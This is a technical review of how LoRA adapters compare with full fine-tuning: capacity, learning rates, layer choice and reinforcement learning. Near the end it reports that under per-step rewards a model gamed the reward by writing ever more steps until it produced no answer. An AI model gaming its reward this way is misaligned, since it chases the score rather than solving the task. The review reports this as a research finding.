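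On a very small model of 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter 3.40 and a rank-1 adapter 2.39. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored between 2.0 and 2.5, and the amount was still rising when training stopped. The 2-bit figure is therefore about right, perhaps a little low. But these results took very long training. For the small model, stopping after 16,000 steps instead of 256,000 cut the stored amount by 14% to 34%. Many ordinary fine-tuning runs last only a few hundred steps, so an adapter with enough capacity for the data may still not have time to learn it.

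How capacity grows with rank is less clear. Tan and colleagues found that each parameter stores more at higher ranks. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also reports that higher ranks memorise more in total, but it found that low ranks store more per parameter. That paper tested pieces of knowledge in text, which a model can partly relate to what it already knows, so the two results may not conflict.

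Biderman and colleagues' scores provide another check on the estimate. Adapters on all seven matrices in each layer of Llama-2-7B have about 2.5 million parameters per unit of rank. At 2 bits per parameter, that gives 80 million bits at rank 16, 320 million at rank 64 and 1.28 billion at rank 256.

| Training data | Rough size in bits | Ranks with enough capacity | Ranks that came close to full fine-tuning |
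|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 20 billion | none | none |
| Mathematical web pages | 14.7 billion | none | none |
| Math answers | 103 million | 64 and 256 | 64 and 256 |
| Programming answers | 73 million | 16, 64 and 256 | 256 only |

The first three rows fit well. (The mathematical web pages total 14.7 billion tokens, and the run repeated some of them to reach 20 billion.) The last row does not fit. Rank 64 had four times the estimated capacity needed to store the programming answers, yet after four passes it solved 41.7% of HumanEval, against 47.0% for full fine-tuning. Since the estimate already overstates what the task needs, the adapters had enough capacity, and something else must have kept them from using it.

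### The learning rate

One possible factor is the learning rate, which needs to be much higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues estimate that it should be about ten times as high. Thinking Machines ran both methods on 14 Llama and Qwen models and fitted a factor of 9.8. They have no satisfactory explanation for the factor of ten, and they suggest about 15 for very short runs.

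O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found an even larger factor, about 33, in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. The best learning rates were 0.001 for LoRA and about 0.00003 for full fine-tuning. The runs were short, at about 310 steps with a batch size of 16, and neighbouring rates in the search differed by about a factor of three, so 33 is only approximate.

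The ratio also depends on how LoRA is set up. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) studied the usual starting point, with random numbers in A and zeros in B. If the update is divided by the rank, the best learning rate hardly changes with rank, as Thinking Machines also found. Without the division, the best rate halves each time the rank quadruples. If B starts with random numbers and A with zeros, and the update isn't divided by the rank, the best rate is the same at every rank and close to the best rate for full fine-tuning.

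A comparison that uses one learning rate for both methods usually puts LoRA at a disadvantage. In *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on reasoning problems, using a rate of 0.00005 for every method. Full fine-tuning scored 32.9% on a set of 500 competition problems, and rank-128 LoRA scored 20.6%. That rate is normal for full fine-tuning but low for LoRA, so the 12-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of low rank.

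Using the same learning rate for different ranks can mislead in the same way. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives an example from research on whether a model can pick up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. An earlier study used one learning rate and found that the trait passed on most strongly at middle ranks. The 2026 paper reproduced this result, then tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the trait passed on most strongly at the lowest ranks.

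The most careful test of tuning comes from *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, in which researchers trained models of 400 million weights to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. They first fixed the learning rates at the usual ratio of ten and ran each setting with 15 random seeds. Full fine-tuning led by 2.1 points on the encoder, a model that reads the whole prompt at once and outputs a label. They then searched for each method's best rate on separate data. Both best rates were a quarter of the original ones, so the ratio stayed the same, but LoRA now scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The right ratio therefore doesn't guarantee that LoRA will match full fine-tuning, because LoRA is more sensitive to its learning rate. On the separate data, the original rates had left LoRA 3.4 points below its best score and full fine-tuning only 0.2 points below.

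The same study shows that the form of the training answers affects how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning. On the decoder, a model that writes text from left to right, LoRA scored 78.7% and full fine-tuning 81.3% when trained to write only "safe" or "unsafe". When the training answers also gave a one-sentence reason after the verdict, LoRA scored 82.7% and full fine-tuning 82.6%. The reason cannot influence a verdict already written, so it must have helped during training. A meaningless sentence of the same length did not help. However, the researchers did not tune the decoder's learning rates, so the gap with one-word answers may have had the same cause as the encoder's.

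A poorly chosen learning rate could also explain part of the gap that Biderman and colleagues found between LoRA and full fine-tuning in continued pretraining. They report a thorough search for both methods, but they list the same rate, 0.00001, for both on code. On mathematical web pages, LoRA's rate was four times that of full fine-tuning. If LoRA works best at ten times the full fine-tuning rate, tuning accounts for some of the gap on both datasets. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because the data exceeded even the rank-256 adapter's estimated capacity more than tenfold. In SFT on code, the rates for ranks 16 and 64 were close to the best that their search found, so the weak results there remain unexplained.

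### Large batches

Training software computes each update from a batch of examples, and larger batches make better use of many processors. Thinking Machines found that larger batches can hurt LoRA's performance. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA's loss was close to that of full fine-tuning at a batch size of 32, and the small gap shrank during training. With larger batches, the gap was wider and persisted, and raising the rank did not narrow it.

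Limited capacity is therefore probably not the cause. Thinking Machines attribute the penalty to the form of the update, because training two matrices whose product changes W is a different optimisation problem from training W directly, and a harder one on this data. They add that both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the penalty may seldom matter in practice.

Batch size still complicates comparisons between studies. A larger batch means fewer updates if the amount of data is fixed, but more data if the number of updates is fixed. In the second case, *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) reports that larger batches give better results. Biderman and colleagues used batches of 192 for programming answers and 768 for math answers, which may have been large enough to hurt LoRA's results. But an effect that doesn't depend on rank cannot explain why rank 256 caught up with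 full fine-tuning on code and rank 64 did not.

### Attempts to make LoRA behave like full fine-tuning

The product form can be analysed directly. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix, and η for the learning rate. In its simplest form, full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG. LoRA takes a step in B and in A at the same time. Leaving out the factor α/r, the resulting change in the product BA is

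−η(G AᵀA + BBᵀ G) + η² G AᵀBᵀ G

B is zero at the start, so the update reduces to −ηG AᵀA. Suppose A has a single row, (3, 0), and one row of the gradient is (1, 1). Full fine-tuning would move both entries equally. LoRA multiplies the gradient row by AᵀA and gets (9, 0), so it moves the first entry nine times as far as full fine-tuning would and leaves the second unchanged. A higher rank preserves more directions, but LoRA still stretches them unevenly.

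*LOFT* (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, LoFT, designed to remove these distortions. It updates A and B in turn, which eliminates the η² term, and rescales each gradient to undo the stretching. It also corrects the optimiser's running averages, which combine past gradients computed with different values of A or B. With all these corrections and no limit on rank, LoFT is identical to full fine-tuning. It uses up to 26% more memory than LoRA.

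On eight tests of common sense, LoFT at rank 16 averaged 80.5% with Llama-2-7B, compared with 68.7% for LoRA. This gap is probably due more to a weak LoRA run than to any advantage of LoFT, because LoRA averaged 73.6% with the older and weaker LLaMA-7B. With Llama-2, LoRA scored only 50.1% on a test of yes-or-no questions. With Llama-3-8B, LoFT led by 0.7 points.

LoFT is one of dozens of methods proposed as improvements on LoRA, and most were tested with little tuning. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), Lee, Ko and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 reported results for only one fixed learning rate. They then tuned nine variants and plain LoRA over a wide range of rates. The next table compares LoRA with PiSSA, which starts its adapter from the components of W with the largest singular values. The scores are average percentages on two math benchmarks for Gemma-3-1B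 at rank 128.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.002 | 13.3 | 9.6 |

At 0.0002 PiSSA looks clearly better than LoRA, but at 0.00063 LoRA scores higher. Their best scores differ by only 0.2 points. Best scores were also close on other models. On Qwen3-0.6B all ten methods finished within 0.84 points of one another, including LoFT and RandLoRA, the full-rank method that had outdone LoRA on image classification. Lee and colleagues also tried four of the variants on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights, where the largest spread was 1.8 points.

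They attribute the different best learning rates to the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots. Compared with LoRA, PiSSA starts with about ten times the curvature and needs about a tenth of the learning rate. So most variants seem to change which settings work best but leave the best achievable result about the same. This does not show that LoRA is as good as full fine-tuning, since all ten methods may share the same limits.

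### Random variation between runs

Differences of a point or two can also arise by chance. A different random seed changes the order of the training examples and the starting values in A, and often the final score. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026) adapted image models to find man-made objects in sonar pictures of the sea floor. From single runs, they first concluded that LoRA matches full fine-tuning only when the underlying model is large enough. The pattern disappeared when they repeated every run with three seeds, because it had come from one unlucky run of the small model at rank 4.

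In Zimmerman and colleagues' experiment, LoRA at rank 64 averaged 0.679 across three seeds on their measure of detection quality, compared with 0.698 for full fine-tuning and 0.300 for the model without fine-tuning. Rank 4 did as well as rank 64. The 95% interval for full fine-tuning's lead runs from about −0.04 to +0.08, so the experiment found no clear difference between the methods but can't exclude a moderate advantage for full fine-tuning. For the small model, the interval is more than twice as wide.

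O'Neill and colleagues compared rank-64 LoRA with full fine-tuning in 72 settings, matching model, dataset and batch size and using the best learning rate for each method. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72, a pattern that no single pair of runs could reveal. The difference was small: LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model. LoRA's loss fell as rank increased to about 64 and then levelled off, and rank 32 was almost as good. Within a given model and dataset, runs with lower loss also tended to do better on the task, though the correlation ranged from weak to strong. So on a few thousand examples, a well-tuned adapter seems to do slightly worse than full fine-tuning, but usually not by enough to notice in use.

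### What remains in dispute

For SFT on up to about 100 million tokens, the studies all find that LoRA comes very close to full fine-tuning if the rank is high, the learning rate suits LoRA and the adapters include the MLP layers. Adapters on attention alone do worse. Much of the older disagreement came from comparisons that didn't meet one of these conditions. For continued pretraining on billions of tokens, both sides accept that LoRA falls behind, and the capacity estimate explains why.

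The results for low ranks on code are harder to explain. O'Neill and colleagues found rank 64 sufficient on every task they tested, but Biderman and colleagues found it insufficient on 73 million tokens of programming answers. The amount of data differs, but by the capacity estimate rank 64 should have been ample for both. The studies also disagree about α. At rank 256, Biderman and colleagues found that an α of 512 was much better than 32 at every learning rate they tried, whereas Thinking Machines and O'Neill and colleagues found no value better than 32. The studies also used different optimisers, and no experiment here varies the optimiser, α and the rank together on the same code dataset.

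The kind of task may matter too. Besides their run with Llama-3-8B, Tang and colleagues trained three smaller models on three datasets, this time searching over learning rates and ranks. CounterFact contains false statements, such as a wrong location for a landmark, which the model cannot infer from its pretraining. MedMCQA contains multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and the third dataset is for training models to write database queries. Each cell below gives the full fine-tuning score, then the score for the best LoRA rank.

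| Dataset | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 65.5 / 60.8 | 75.0 / 70.8 | 76.5 / 70.9 |
| MedMCQA | 42.2 / 46.2 | 55.4 / 57.7 | 59.6 / 61.9 |
| Database queries | 72.8 / 71.9 | 74.8 / 74.4 | 75.1 / 75.2 |

Each score comes from a single run, but on each of the first two datasets the same method wins on all three models. Full fine-tuning seems to be better for learning new facts, which would be consistent with adapters having too little capacity. But a higher rank did not reliably help. On Gemma-3-1B, rank 128 scored six points lower than rank 16. On the medical questions, LoRA may have won because its restricted updates prevent overfitting, but Tang and colleagues did not test this. They built a method that trains both kinds of update and chooses between them for each matrix at each step. In all nine cases, it beat the better of the two methods or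 came within 1.5 points of it, but it needs at least as much memory as full fine-tuning.

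## Which parts of the network have to change?

The first LoRA adapters changed only attention matrices. Later experiments on language models suggest that adapters work better on the MLP layers alone than on the attention layers alone. But some vision models adapt well when only their attention layers change, and some networks have learned new tasks with every attention and MLP matrix frozen. Which parts have to change depends largely on how the new task differs from what the network already does.

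### From attention-only adapters to all layers

Hu and colleagues froze the MLP matrices to keep their experiments simple and their adapters small, and left adapting them to future work. Many later papers also froze these matrices, following the LoRA paper, although it had not compared freezing them with adapting them.

Hu and colleagues compared adapting different attention matrices in GPT-3, training about 18 million parameters each time. On WikiSQL, the query matrices alone at rank 8 scored 70.4%, and query and key at rank 4 scored 71.4%. Query and value at rank 4 scored 73.7%, as did all four matrices at rank 2. Extra rank did not make up for a poor choice of matrix. The query matrices alone scored 70.0% even at rank 64, while query and value at rank 1 scored 73.4% with a thirty-second of the parameters. One likely reason is that changing the queries and keys only redirects attention,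 while the value and output matrices affect what the tokens pass on.

Two years later, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) made the case for adapting every layer in *QLoRA*, which describes a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in about 4 bits each. They trained the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers written by another model. They could not match full fine-tuning with adapters on only the query and value matrices, but they could with adapters on every matrix in the transformer layers, and the rank then made no difference between 8 and 256. They also point out that adapters use little of the memory needed for training, so leaving some out saves very little.

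Biderman and colleagues suspect that rank seemed not to matter because α stayed fixed as the rank rose. But they also found that the choice of layers matters. They trained Llama-2-7B on the programming answers for up to four passes, with adapters on attention, the MLP or both, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Attention-only adapters did worse than the other two options, and most of the gain from adapting both came from the MLP.

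### A comparison with equal numbers of parameters

MLP adapters are bigger than attention adapters of the same rank because the MLP matrices are bigger. In Llama-2-7B, each unit of rank adds about 1.45 million parameters on the MLP and 1.05 million on attention. The MLP adapters might therefore have performed better only because they had more trainable parameters.

Thinking Machines ruled this out on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared attention-only adapters at rank 256, with 0.25 billion parameters, with MLP-only adapters at rank 128, with 0.24 billion. The MLP adapters still learned better, and adding attention adapters to them brought no further gain. (In the QLoRA experiments, adapting both had been somewhat better than adapting the MLP alone.)

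Attention-only adapters also did worse on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model replaces each MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, in this case eight. Thinking Machines gave each expert its own adapter. Attention-only adapters did worse in RL on math problems and in SFT on a small set of reasoning examples too. A rank-256 adapter is unlikely to run out of capacity on so little data. Thinking Machines instead suspects that adapters have to cover the layers that hold most of the weights. This argument depends on treating fine-tuning as a small perturbation of the model.

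The evidence for adapting the MLP is especially consistent when the goal is to store facts. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* found that MLP-only adapters did better than attention-only ones in every setting it tested. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) trained adapters to store a document's content, so that a model could answer questions about it with little or none of the text in its prompt. Attention-only adapters scored 0.02 to 0.09 lower than MLP-only ones on ROUGE-L, which measures an answer's overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the document in the prompt, MLP-only adapters did about as well as adapters on all layers, scoring 0.207 versus 0.208 on questions about stories and 0.231 versus 0.221 on questions about patient records.

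### Which MLP matrices, and which layers?

Some tasks need only part of the MLP. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes training reasoning models to be safer without making them worse at reasoning. On models with 14 billion weights, rank-1 adapters on the MLP balanced safety and reasoning about as well as rank-1 adapters on all layers. Adapting the up matrix alone often did as well as adapting the whole MLP, and on two coding benchmarks it did better. Adapting only the down matrix was clearly worse. Adapting only layers 17 to 32, in the middle of the network, was nearly sufficient.

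However, the best layers to adapt differ between studies. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* found that adapters on the first 16 layers of a 32-layer Llama model sometimes stored facts better than adapters on all 32.

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained rank-1 adapters throughout a model to improve its reasoning, then removed some of them. Removing the attention adapters made the model worse, but it still beat the base model. Without the MLP adapters, it did badly on all three benchmarks and fell below the base model on one of them. Removing single adapters changed the model's output most in the middle-to-late layers, and removing those on the gate matrix had the largest average effect.

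Removal tests like this one can exaggerate a part's importance. Adapters trained together come to depend on one another, so the attention adapters might have done better if they had been trained without MLP adapters. The drop below the base model suggests that the remaining adapters were harmful by themselves. Training each option separately, as Thinking Machines did, is a better way to choose where to put adapters.

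### Frozen layers also take part in the change

A frozen MLP block can behave differently after fine-tuning because its inputs change. Suppose one unit in the block outputs zero for any input below 1. If an adapter in the attention layer raises the unit's input from 0.9 to 1.1, the unit switches on even though its weights haven't changed.

*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) measured how much the MLP and attention blocks each contribute to an adapter's effect when only the query, key and value matrices have adapters. The study intervened on each block's output and recorded how far the predictions shifted. The MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total shift and the attention blocks for 41.6%. The MLP share stayed between 57.3% and 59.5% on four datasets that included Chinese, English, code and dialogue.

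This helps explain why attention-only adapters work as well as they do, since they can use everything the frozen MLP already computes. It also means that we can't tell which weights have to change from where a behaviour changes. If the MLP accounts for a large share of the change in such a measurement, that is therefore weak evidence for putting adapters on the MLP.

### Attention-only training in vision

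A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, typically of 16 × 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a token. In *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2022) took models trained on ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels and fine-tuned them for images of 384 × 384. They trained the attention matrices with no limit on rank. For the medium-sized model, ViT-B, accuracy was 84.3% whether they fine-tuned only the attention weights or all the weights, and 84.1% when they fine-tuned only the MLP. Fine-tuning only the MLP gave slightly lower accuracy than fine-tuning only attention on all three model sizes, although the MLP has twice as many weights.

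This task is particularly well suited to fine-tuning attention. The larger image has 576 patches instead of 196, so each patch has about three times as many others to attend to. The objects and labels stay the same, so fine-tuning mostly has to change how the patches exchange information.

The results were more mixed when Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on new sets of categories. The table gives accuracy in percent on iNaturalist 2018, a large collection of plant and animal photographs, and on two small datasets, one of cars and one of flowers.

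| Model | Weights trained | iNaturalist | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (22 million weights) | all | 68.0 | 89.7 | 96.8 |
| | attention | 60.6 | 89.8 | 96.9 |
| | MLP | 64.4 | 88.3 | 96.1 |
| ViT-L (304 million weights) | all | 75.9 | 93.8 | 98.3 |
| | attention | 75.3 | 93.8 | 98.4 |
| | MLP | 75.4 | 93.0 | 97.6 |

On the small datasets, training only the attention layers works as well as training the whole network. Touvron and colleagues think training fewer weights prevents overfitting. On iNaturalist, the small model scores 7.4 points lower than with full fine-tuning, which they attribute to the limited capacity of its attention layers, while the large model scores only 0.6 lower. Each score comes from a single run, so the 0.1-point differences on cars and flowers are not meaningful, but the small model's 7.4-point drop is far too large to be noise.

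*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024) also stresses attention, but for the opposite reason. A new network trained to imitate only the attention patterns of a pretrained one matched ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. The pretrained patterns were useful without any changes, and the new network learned the rest itself. So a part of the network can hold much of what was learned in pretraining without being the part that fine-tuning most needs to change.

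Some projects choose which layers to train based on their goal. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trained only the attention layers of ViT-B, about a third of its weights, to make the model attend to the parts of a picture that people look at. It froze the rest to limit forgetting.

### Training only the biases

Many networks compute Wx + b in each layer, where the bias b is a vector that doesn't depend on the input x. In BERT, an early language model, the biases make up less than 0.1% of the parameters. *BitFit* (Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trained only the biases and a final classification layer, and got results comparable to full fine-tuning. Of the biases, training only those of the query matrix and the second MLP matrix worked nearly as well.

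A constant vector can have this much effect because later steps multiply it by other values. Adding b to a query q changes its match with a key k from q·k to q·k + b·k, so any token whose key points in the direction of b receives more attention, whatever the query was. *Unfreeze with Care* (2022) notes that in the original experiments, training a random subset of the model's parameters worked less well than training the biases.

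The LoRA paper compares BitFit, which trains only the biases, with full fine-tuning and LoRA. With RoBERTa-Base, BitFit scored higher than full fine-tuning on the small RTE dataset (81.5% to 78.7%) but lower on the much larger MNLI (84.7% to 87.6%). With GPT-3, BitFit scored higher than full fine-tuning on MNLI (91.0% to 89.5%) but lower on WikiSQL (71.3% to 73.8%). LoRA scored higher than BitFit on both GPT-3 tasks with a third as many trained parameters, so a shortage of trained parameters does not explain BitFit's lower scores.

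### Frozen transformers and new kinds of data

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested tasks further from the original training data. They adapted GPT-2, which had been trained only on text, to classify images, predict how proteins fold and carry out operations on bit strings. They froze the attention and MLP matrices and trained new input and output layers, the vectors that mark each token's position, and the layer norms. A layer norm brings each token's vector to a standard size, then multiplies every entry by a trained scale and adds a trained shift. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the trained parameters made up 0.086% of the network.

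The frozen model solved both bit tasks perfectly. On CIFAR-10, its largest version reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 70.3% for a fully trained transformer. But the fully trained transformer had no pretraining, and it had only three layers because Lu and colleagues found deeper ones hard to train on so little data. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how the frozen GPT-2 would perform against a fully fine-tuned one.

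Other controls in the paper make the result look less remarkable. The smallest pretrained GPT-2 scored 68.2% on CIFAR-10, while the same network with random frozen weights scored 61.7%, so pretraining on text added only 6.5 points. Training the output layer alone gave 25%, and training the layer norms as well raised this to 54%, a much larger gain.

The frozen model was also too restricted for some tasks. On a harder version of CIFAR-10, its accuracy was about 39% on both training and test images, whereas a three-layer transformer reached 70% on the training images and 42% on the test images. On ordinary CIFAR-10, unfreezing the MLP raised the score from 68.2% to 76.6%. When attention was unfrozen instead, training broke down and the score fell to 47.7%. However, Lu and colleagues had kept the learning rate they used for the frozen model, which they call suboptimal. Unfreezing the MLP and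 only the last attention layer raised the score to 80.0%.

In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) concluded that freezing had appeared to work only because of untuned learning rates. After tuning them, they found that pretrained transformers matched or beat training from scratch on every task, but only if training updated the whole model. So text pretraining helps with other kinds of data, but a frozen network doesn't get the full benefit.

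### Matching the layers to the shift

People who fine-tune only part of an image classifier usually choose the last few layers. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this is always best by training one block of a network at a time on a small amount of new data. The tests mostly used convolutional networks, which have no attention layers.

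The best block to train depended on what had changed. When the new images were blurred or otherwise corrupted, training only the first block beat full fine-tuning by almost 3 points. When the classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of members, such as different vegetables under "vegetable", a middle block was best. When the labels changed, so that class 0 became class 9, class 1 became class 8 and so on, the last layer was best.

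Which layer has to change depends on how the new task differs from the old one. Suppose a two-layer network computes v·φ(Bx), where φ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. If a faulty camera replaces every input x with Mx, and M has an inverse, then replacing B with BM⁻¹ repairs the network exactly, because BM⁻¹Mx = Bx. Changing v usually can't repair it. If every correct answer changes sign instead, replacing v with −v is enough.

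Full fine-tuning could find either solution, but with few examples it may not. Lee, Chen and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which the new data contain a few directions that the old data lacked. Training only B teaches the network these directions and leaves everything else intact. Training both layers also changes v to fit the few new examples, which causes errors on other inputs.

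They found a similar pattern in a vision transformer, with three runs per setting. The medical images came from hospitals with different lighting, and the satellite images came from regions with different buildings.

| Part trained | Medical images, % correct | Satellite images, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| embedding layer (the first) | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| first three blocks | 92.5 | 39.8 |
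| last three blocks | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |
| everything | 92.3 | 38.9 |

Picking the best of several blocks gives partial training more chances to win than full fine-tuning. But the best block was the one the type of shift would suggest, and luck alone would not produce that pattern. Partial training has an advantage mainly on small datasets, and on corrupted images the advantage shrank as the number of training examples grew. It is also hard to choose the right block without trying them all. An automatic rule that picks the layers with the largest gradients relative to their weights beat full fine-tuning but not the best block chosen by hand.

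### Parts that standard adapters miss

Adapting "all layers" normally means adapting the seven matrices of a Llama-style model, but other architectures have other parts. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot by turning random noise into a movement over several steps. Separate timestep modules supply the current step to the rest of the network, partly by setting the scales in its normalisation layers. The training software's standard adapter settings left these modules out. The paper compared rank-32 adapters on the timestep modules alone with rank-32 adapters on attention and MLP. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 85.0% of attempts. After 20 training steps, it succeeded in 90.0% with the timestep adapters and 83.4% with the attention and MLP adapters. After 100 training steps, the rates were 93.0% and 91.4%.

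Adapter software finds matrices by name, so it can also miss some by accident. In the small language model LFM2.5, the attention output and MLP matrices have different names from those in Llama, and some layers use short convolutions instead of attention. A list of Llama names matches only some of the matrices, so the rest stay frozen. *MeMo* (2026) reports a large gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning on this model and attributes it to the mismatch, though someone who saw only the scores might attribute it to low rank.

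### What could reconcile these results?

The amount of data explains much of the disagreement. Training attention alone is enough for cars and flowers but not for the larger iNaturalist dataset in a small model, and training biases alone is enough for RTE but not for the larger MNLI. With few examples, freezing most weights can even help, because the model is less able to overfit. But the amount of data can't easily explain why attention-only adapters did worse than MLP-only ones even on a small set of reasoning examples.

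The answer also depends on the standard of success. On MNLI, RoBERTa-Base with trained biases reached 97% of the score of full fine-tuning. That would easily pass the 90% test used to measure intrinsic dimension, but it falls clearly short of matching full fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues instead compared a frozen pretrained model with a small model trained from scratch.

Architecture may add to the difference between vision and language. Attention holds about a third of the block weights in both a standard vision transformer and Llama-2-7B, but only about 19% in Llama-3.1-8B, where several query heads share each key and value. Attention-only adapters therefore adapt a smaller share of the newer model. They already did worse in Llama-2-7B, though, so the smaller share can't be the whole explanation.

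The vision and language experiments also differ in that Touvron and colleagues let the attention matrices change freely, while the language-model studies allowed only low-rank changes. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) suggests that this difference could matter. The method uses a score to choose a few matrices to train in full, and trains the rest with LoRA. In its reasoning experiments, the matrices chosen for full training were mostly attention matrices in the later layers, and most MLP matrices were trained with LoRA.

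This is compatible with the finding that attention adapters add nothing to MLP adapters. If useful changes to attention need a high rank, low-rank attention adapters would achieve little, but training the same matrices in full could still help. The selection depends on the method's own score, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with equal numbers of parameters. A more direct test would be to train a language model's attention matrices in full and, separately, its MLP matrices in full, on the same data that Thinking Machines used for their adapters.

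## How small can the update be in reinforcement learning?

Most of the comparisons so far used models trained on examples, where more data needs a higher rank. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and gets little more than a score for each, and much smaller updates can be enough. On math problems, rank-1 adapters have matched full fine-tuning, and a method from early 2026 achieves much of the gain by training only 13 numbers.

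### Rank-1 adapters on math problems

Thinking Machines trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and, separately, on MATH, a collection of harder competition problems. They chose Llama because Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 were pretrained on data that improves their math, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and correct ones earned a reward. A solution's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward of all the solutions to that problem. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This is a policy-gradient method, similar to the widely used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation).

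With the best learning rate for each setting, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates.

A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a much bigger set of generally harder problems. The learning curves were almost identical for full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank. Results were also similar on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competition problems, which were not in the training data. With both methods, the model's solutions grew longer as it learned to check its work and backtrack.

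### One bit per episode

Thinking Machines had expected this result, reasoning that policy-gradient RL provides much less information than SFT. In SFT, every token provides information, so an example of 1,000 tokens can supply on the order of 1,000 bits. In policy-gradient RL, the model has written the tokens itself, so the only new information in an episode (one attempt at a problem) is whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit.

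The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so it supplied at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. The 3 million parameters of a rank-1 adapter can hold 6 million bits at 2 bits each, nearly 20 times as many. By the same count, the 5.3 million episodes used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that training.

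The argument can be made exact. Let R be the reward function, which the model does not know. A policy-gradient update is G = S × Adv, where S is the direction in weight space that makes the episode's text more likely and Adv is the advantage. The mutual information I(X; R) is the number of bits that X reveals about R. Given everything known before the episode,

I(G; R) ≤ I((S, Adv); R) = I(Adv; R | S) ≤ H(Adv)

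The first step holds because G is calculated from S and Adv, so it can't contain more information about R than they do together. The second holds because the model writes its text before it receives the reward, so S alone contains no information about R. The last holds because a quantity can't provide more bits of information than its entropy, H, which measures how uncertain it is. If the advantage can take B different values, its entropy is at most log₂ B, however large the model is.

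With a reward of 0 or 1, the bound depends on how often the model succeeds. Each attempt supplies up to 1 bit of information if the model solves half of its problems, 0.47 bits if it solves a tenth, 0.08 bits if it solves one in a hundred, and none if it never succeeds.

The bound limits how much a model can learn about the reward during training. It does not show that a low-rank update can produce the rewarded behaviour, or that training will find such an update. One bit is enough to specify answers in French instead of English, but a small change can produce those answers only if the model can already write French. Thinking Machines also note that the bound may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An RL method that learns to predict its environment could gain far more information per episode.

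### Rewards that carry more information

If the amount of information determines the rank needed, rewards that carry more information should require higher ranks. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, written for a Stanford course in 2026. He trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with three kinds of reward: one score for the final answer, one for each step of reasoning, or one for each token. The token scores came from comparing the model's probabilities with those of a larger model, Qwen3-8B. The table gives average percent accuracy on 100 new problems over three runs. The untrained model scored about 37.5%.

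| Reward for | Rank 1 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| the final answer | 55.0 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| each step (at its peak) | 46.7 | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| each token | 42.7 | 43.0 | 42.0 |

Rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning under all three rewards. With step rewards, accuracy later collapsed to zero at every rank and in full fine-tuning, because the model learned to write more and more steps until it ran out of room for an answer.

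Gernitis concludes that the information argument is wrong and that training dynamics determine how large an adapter has to be. But his runs were too short to show this. Each had 100 steps of 16 attempts, with at most 1,536 tokens per attempt, or fewer than 2.5 million tokens in all. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about 1.1 million parameters and can hold roughly 2.2 million bits. If each token supplies about one bit, even the richest reward would barely fill the adapter, so the information argument predicts much the same result.

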